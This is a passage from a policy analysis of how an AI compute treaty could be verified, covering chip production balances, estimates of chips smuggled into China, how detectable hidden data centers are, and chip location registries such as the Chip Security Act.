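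In that bound, a chip also counts as accounted for once its owner is known, even if its location isn't. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports, not from lists of serial numbers. A company known to own 2 million chips could keep 20,000 of them in an undeclared building, and none of these figures would change. For a verifier who doesn't trust the owners, the relevant remainder is 17.2 million.

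Inspections could quickly reduce the number of chips unaccounted for if a few companies cooperated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips", but their figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The chip newsletter *Weekly* puts Chinese companies' total at roughly 1.16 million at that date, close to the 1.12 million in the balance. The unit matters to an inspector who counts physical chips, because by Epoch AI's conversion a million H100-equivalents could be about 430,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips or 3.2 million of NVIDIA's older A100s.

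Epoch AI assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, so about 16 million H100-equivalents would have been running at the end of 2025. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, where a search of working data centers would miss them.

The total has also grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold per year. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million of Google's TPUs in the third quarter. If the total stock grew at the same 2.5-fold rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If researchers still couldn't account for 5% of that stock, the missing portion would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

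### How accurate the balance would have to be

A million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak rate could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the Scher agreement, in 42 minutes. They could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals, in 29 days.

To rule out a hidden 90-day run above 10^27 FLOP, the verifier would have to account for all but 320,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 98.4%. To rule out one above 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for all but 320, or 99.998%.

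Estimates based on sales can't provide that accuracy. Epoch AI calculates the number of NVIDIA chips from the company's revenue and estimated prices, so overestimating the average price by 5% would make its count about 5% too low. On a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that error is about a million, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire remainder. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, although errors in separate estimates should partly cancel out in the total. A verifier would need the manufacturers' own records, with an identifier for each chip.

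### Old, Chinese and consumer chips

Even exact records of new chips would leave out some old ones. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It argues that sales have grown so fast that the last two years account for a large majority of the stock. That coverage is enough for studying the industry, but a 1% gap in the total would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which is the cautious choice for an upper bound.

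China's own production is harder to count because a foreign verifier can't rely on TSMC's records for it. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former member of Congress. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Even a small share of world production can be far more than a strict agreement would allow.

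Outsiders also have little information about where Chinese chips go. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower-bound estimates because coverage is limited and information about the country's computing infrastructure is scarce. An agreement could allow inspectors into chip factories, but only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such inspections.

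The balance does not cover consumer GPUs. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs for later research, though they expect low-bandwidth training to make these chips more useful for a violation.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smuggled chips could make up much of the unexplained remainder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

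Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. The first starts with the chips that reportedly left legal supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and news reports. Nearly 90% of them are in the cases that involve Supermicro servers and Megaspeed. In its central case, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect 25% of such diversion. Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give about 1.1 million, but some allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI discounts for both possibilities and reaches a central estimate of 530,000.

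The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the GPUs the company imported and those NVIDIA cataloged. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves 50,000 GPUs, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The difference doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

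The second method begins with sellers in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers import without using these sellers. The central estimate across 2024 and 2025 is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

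The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with those from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
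| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI also took part of its resale market model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller moves, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't measure how many went by other routes.

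A verifier who needs an upper bound should use the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling on that scale into one country would exceed the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for worldwide.

### How large a site can stay hidden?

Hidden chips still need a building, electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how easily an outsider could recognize sites of different sizes. The last column of the table assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak rate.

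| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Others with similar electricity use | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size US businesses | 289 days |

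The largest of these sites stands out because an array of cooling towers is unusual beside a small building. Its 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 m² but need cooling towers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

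Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. The evidence from actual satellite images comes from one program, which Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are too few to show that a better program, or an analyst with more time, couldn't find a 5 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this single analysis doesn't establish the smallest detectable size.

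Electricity records can narrow the search but rarely identify a site on their own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 MW. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer, but it couldn't tell from the load alone whether the customer was training AI models.

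An operator can also hide the site deliberately. It could generate its own electricity, or put the chips in a factory that already needs heavy cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A site at the top of that range could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

Other sensors are of limited help in a search. Instruments that detect vibrations or noise from cooling equipment can reveal an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Network monitoring misses most of a training run's distinctive traffic because that traffic stays inside the building.

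Finding every large site wouldn't limit the total number of hidden chips, because an operator could divide 10,000 chips among ten ordinary-looking buildings and train one model across them. The search and the production balance are more useful together. If the balance allows a million hidden H100-equivalents and the search has ruled out any site above 10,000, hiding all those chips would take at least 100 sites. Each additional site needs staff, deliveries and a power supply, which makes a leak more likely.

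### What intelligence agencies might find

These detection limits come from open research. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may have capabilities that published work doesn't reflect and can combine several methods. An agency might intercept a purchase order or recruit an employee, and neither method depends on the size of the cooling equipment.

Some evidence suggests that governments know about hidden chips long before the public does. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to one buyer and the indictment that made the allegations public. Estimates of smuggling based on public cases can't include investigations that are still secret.

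An agency's failure to find a hidden site is more reassuring if the agency was likely to find one that existed. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden site. If the verifier's agencies would find such a site 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%. Outsiders don't know which detection rate is closer to the truth, and an agency may be unwilling to reveal its methods to other parties to an agreement.

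The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would encourage people to report smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, and that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. After the Senate vote, the bill went to the House of Representatives.

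### Registries and the Chip Security Act

A registry would record each chip's location, so the verifier could get K in the balance directly from it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find a chip location registry in seven and production tracking in six.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create some of the same information. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Mondaq reports that the bill would direct BIS to require a way of tracking the location of exported advanced chips. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

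The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate put a version into its draft of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In November, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised to work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering them on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of AI safety rules who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

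The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, calls the required security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Townhall's author compares the bill with the strict export rules Congress imposed on American satellites in 1998, after which foreign companies developed satellites without American parts. If location tracking led buyers to choose Chinese chips, more of the world's accelerators would be outside the registry.

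The location checks could still show that an exported chip had stopped answering or had moved to another country. Transformer quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald as saying that smugglers usually import GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on to China. A new label wouldn't change the chip's signed identity, so a check could expose this route. But the bill concerns exports, so it would give China no way to count the chips that stay in the United States. A registry for a treaty between the two countries would have to include those chips as well as Huawei's.
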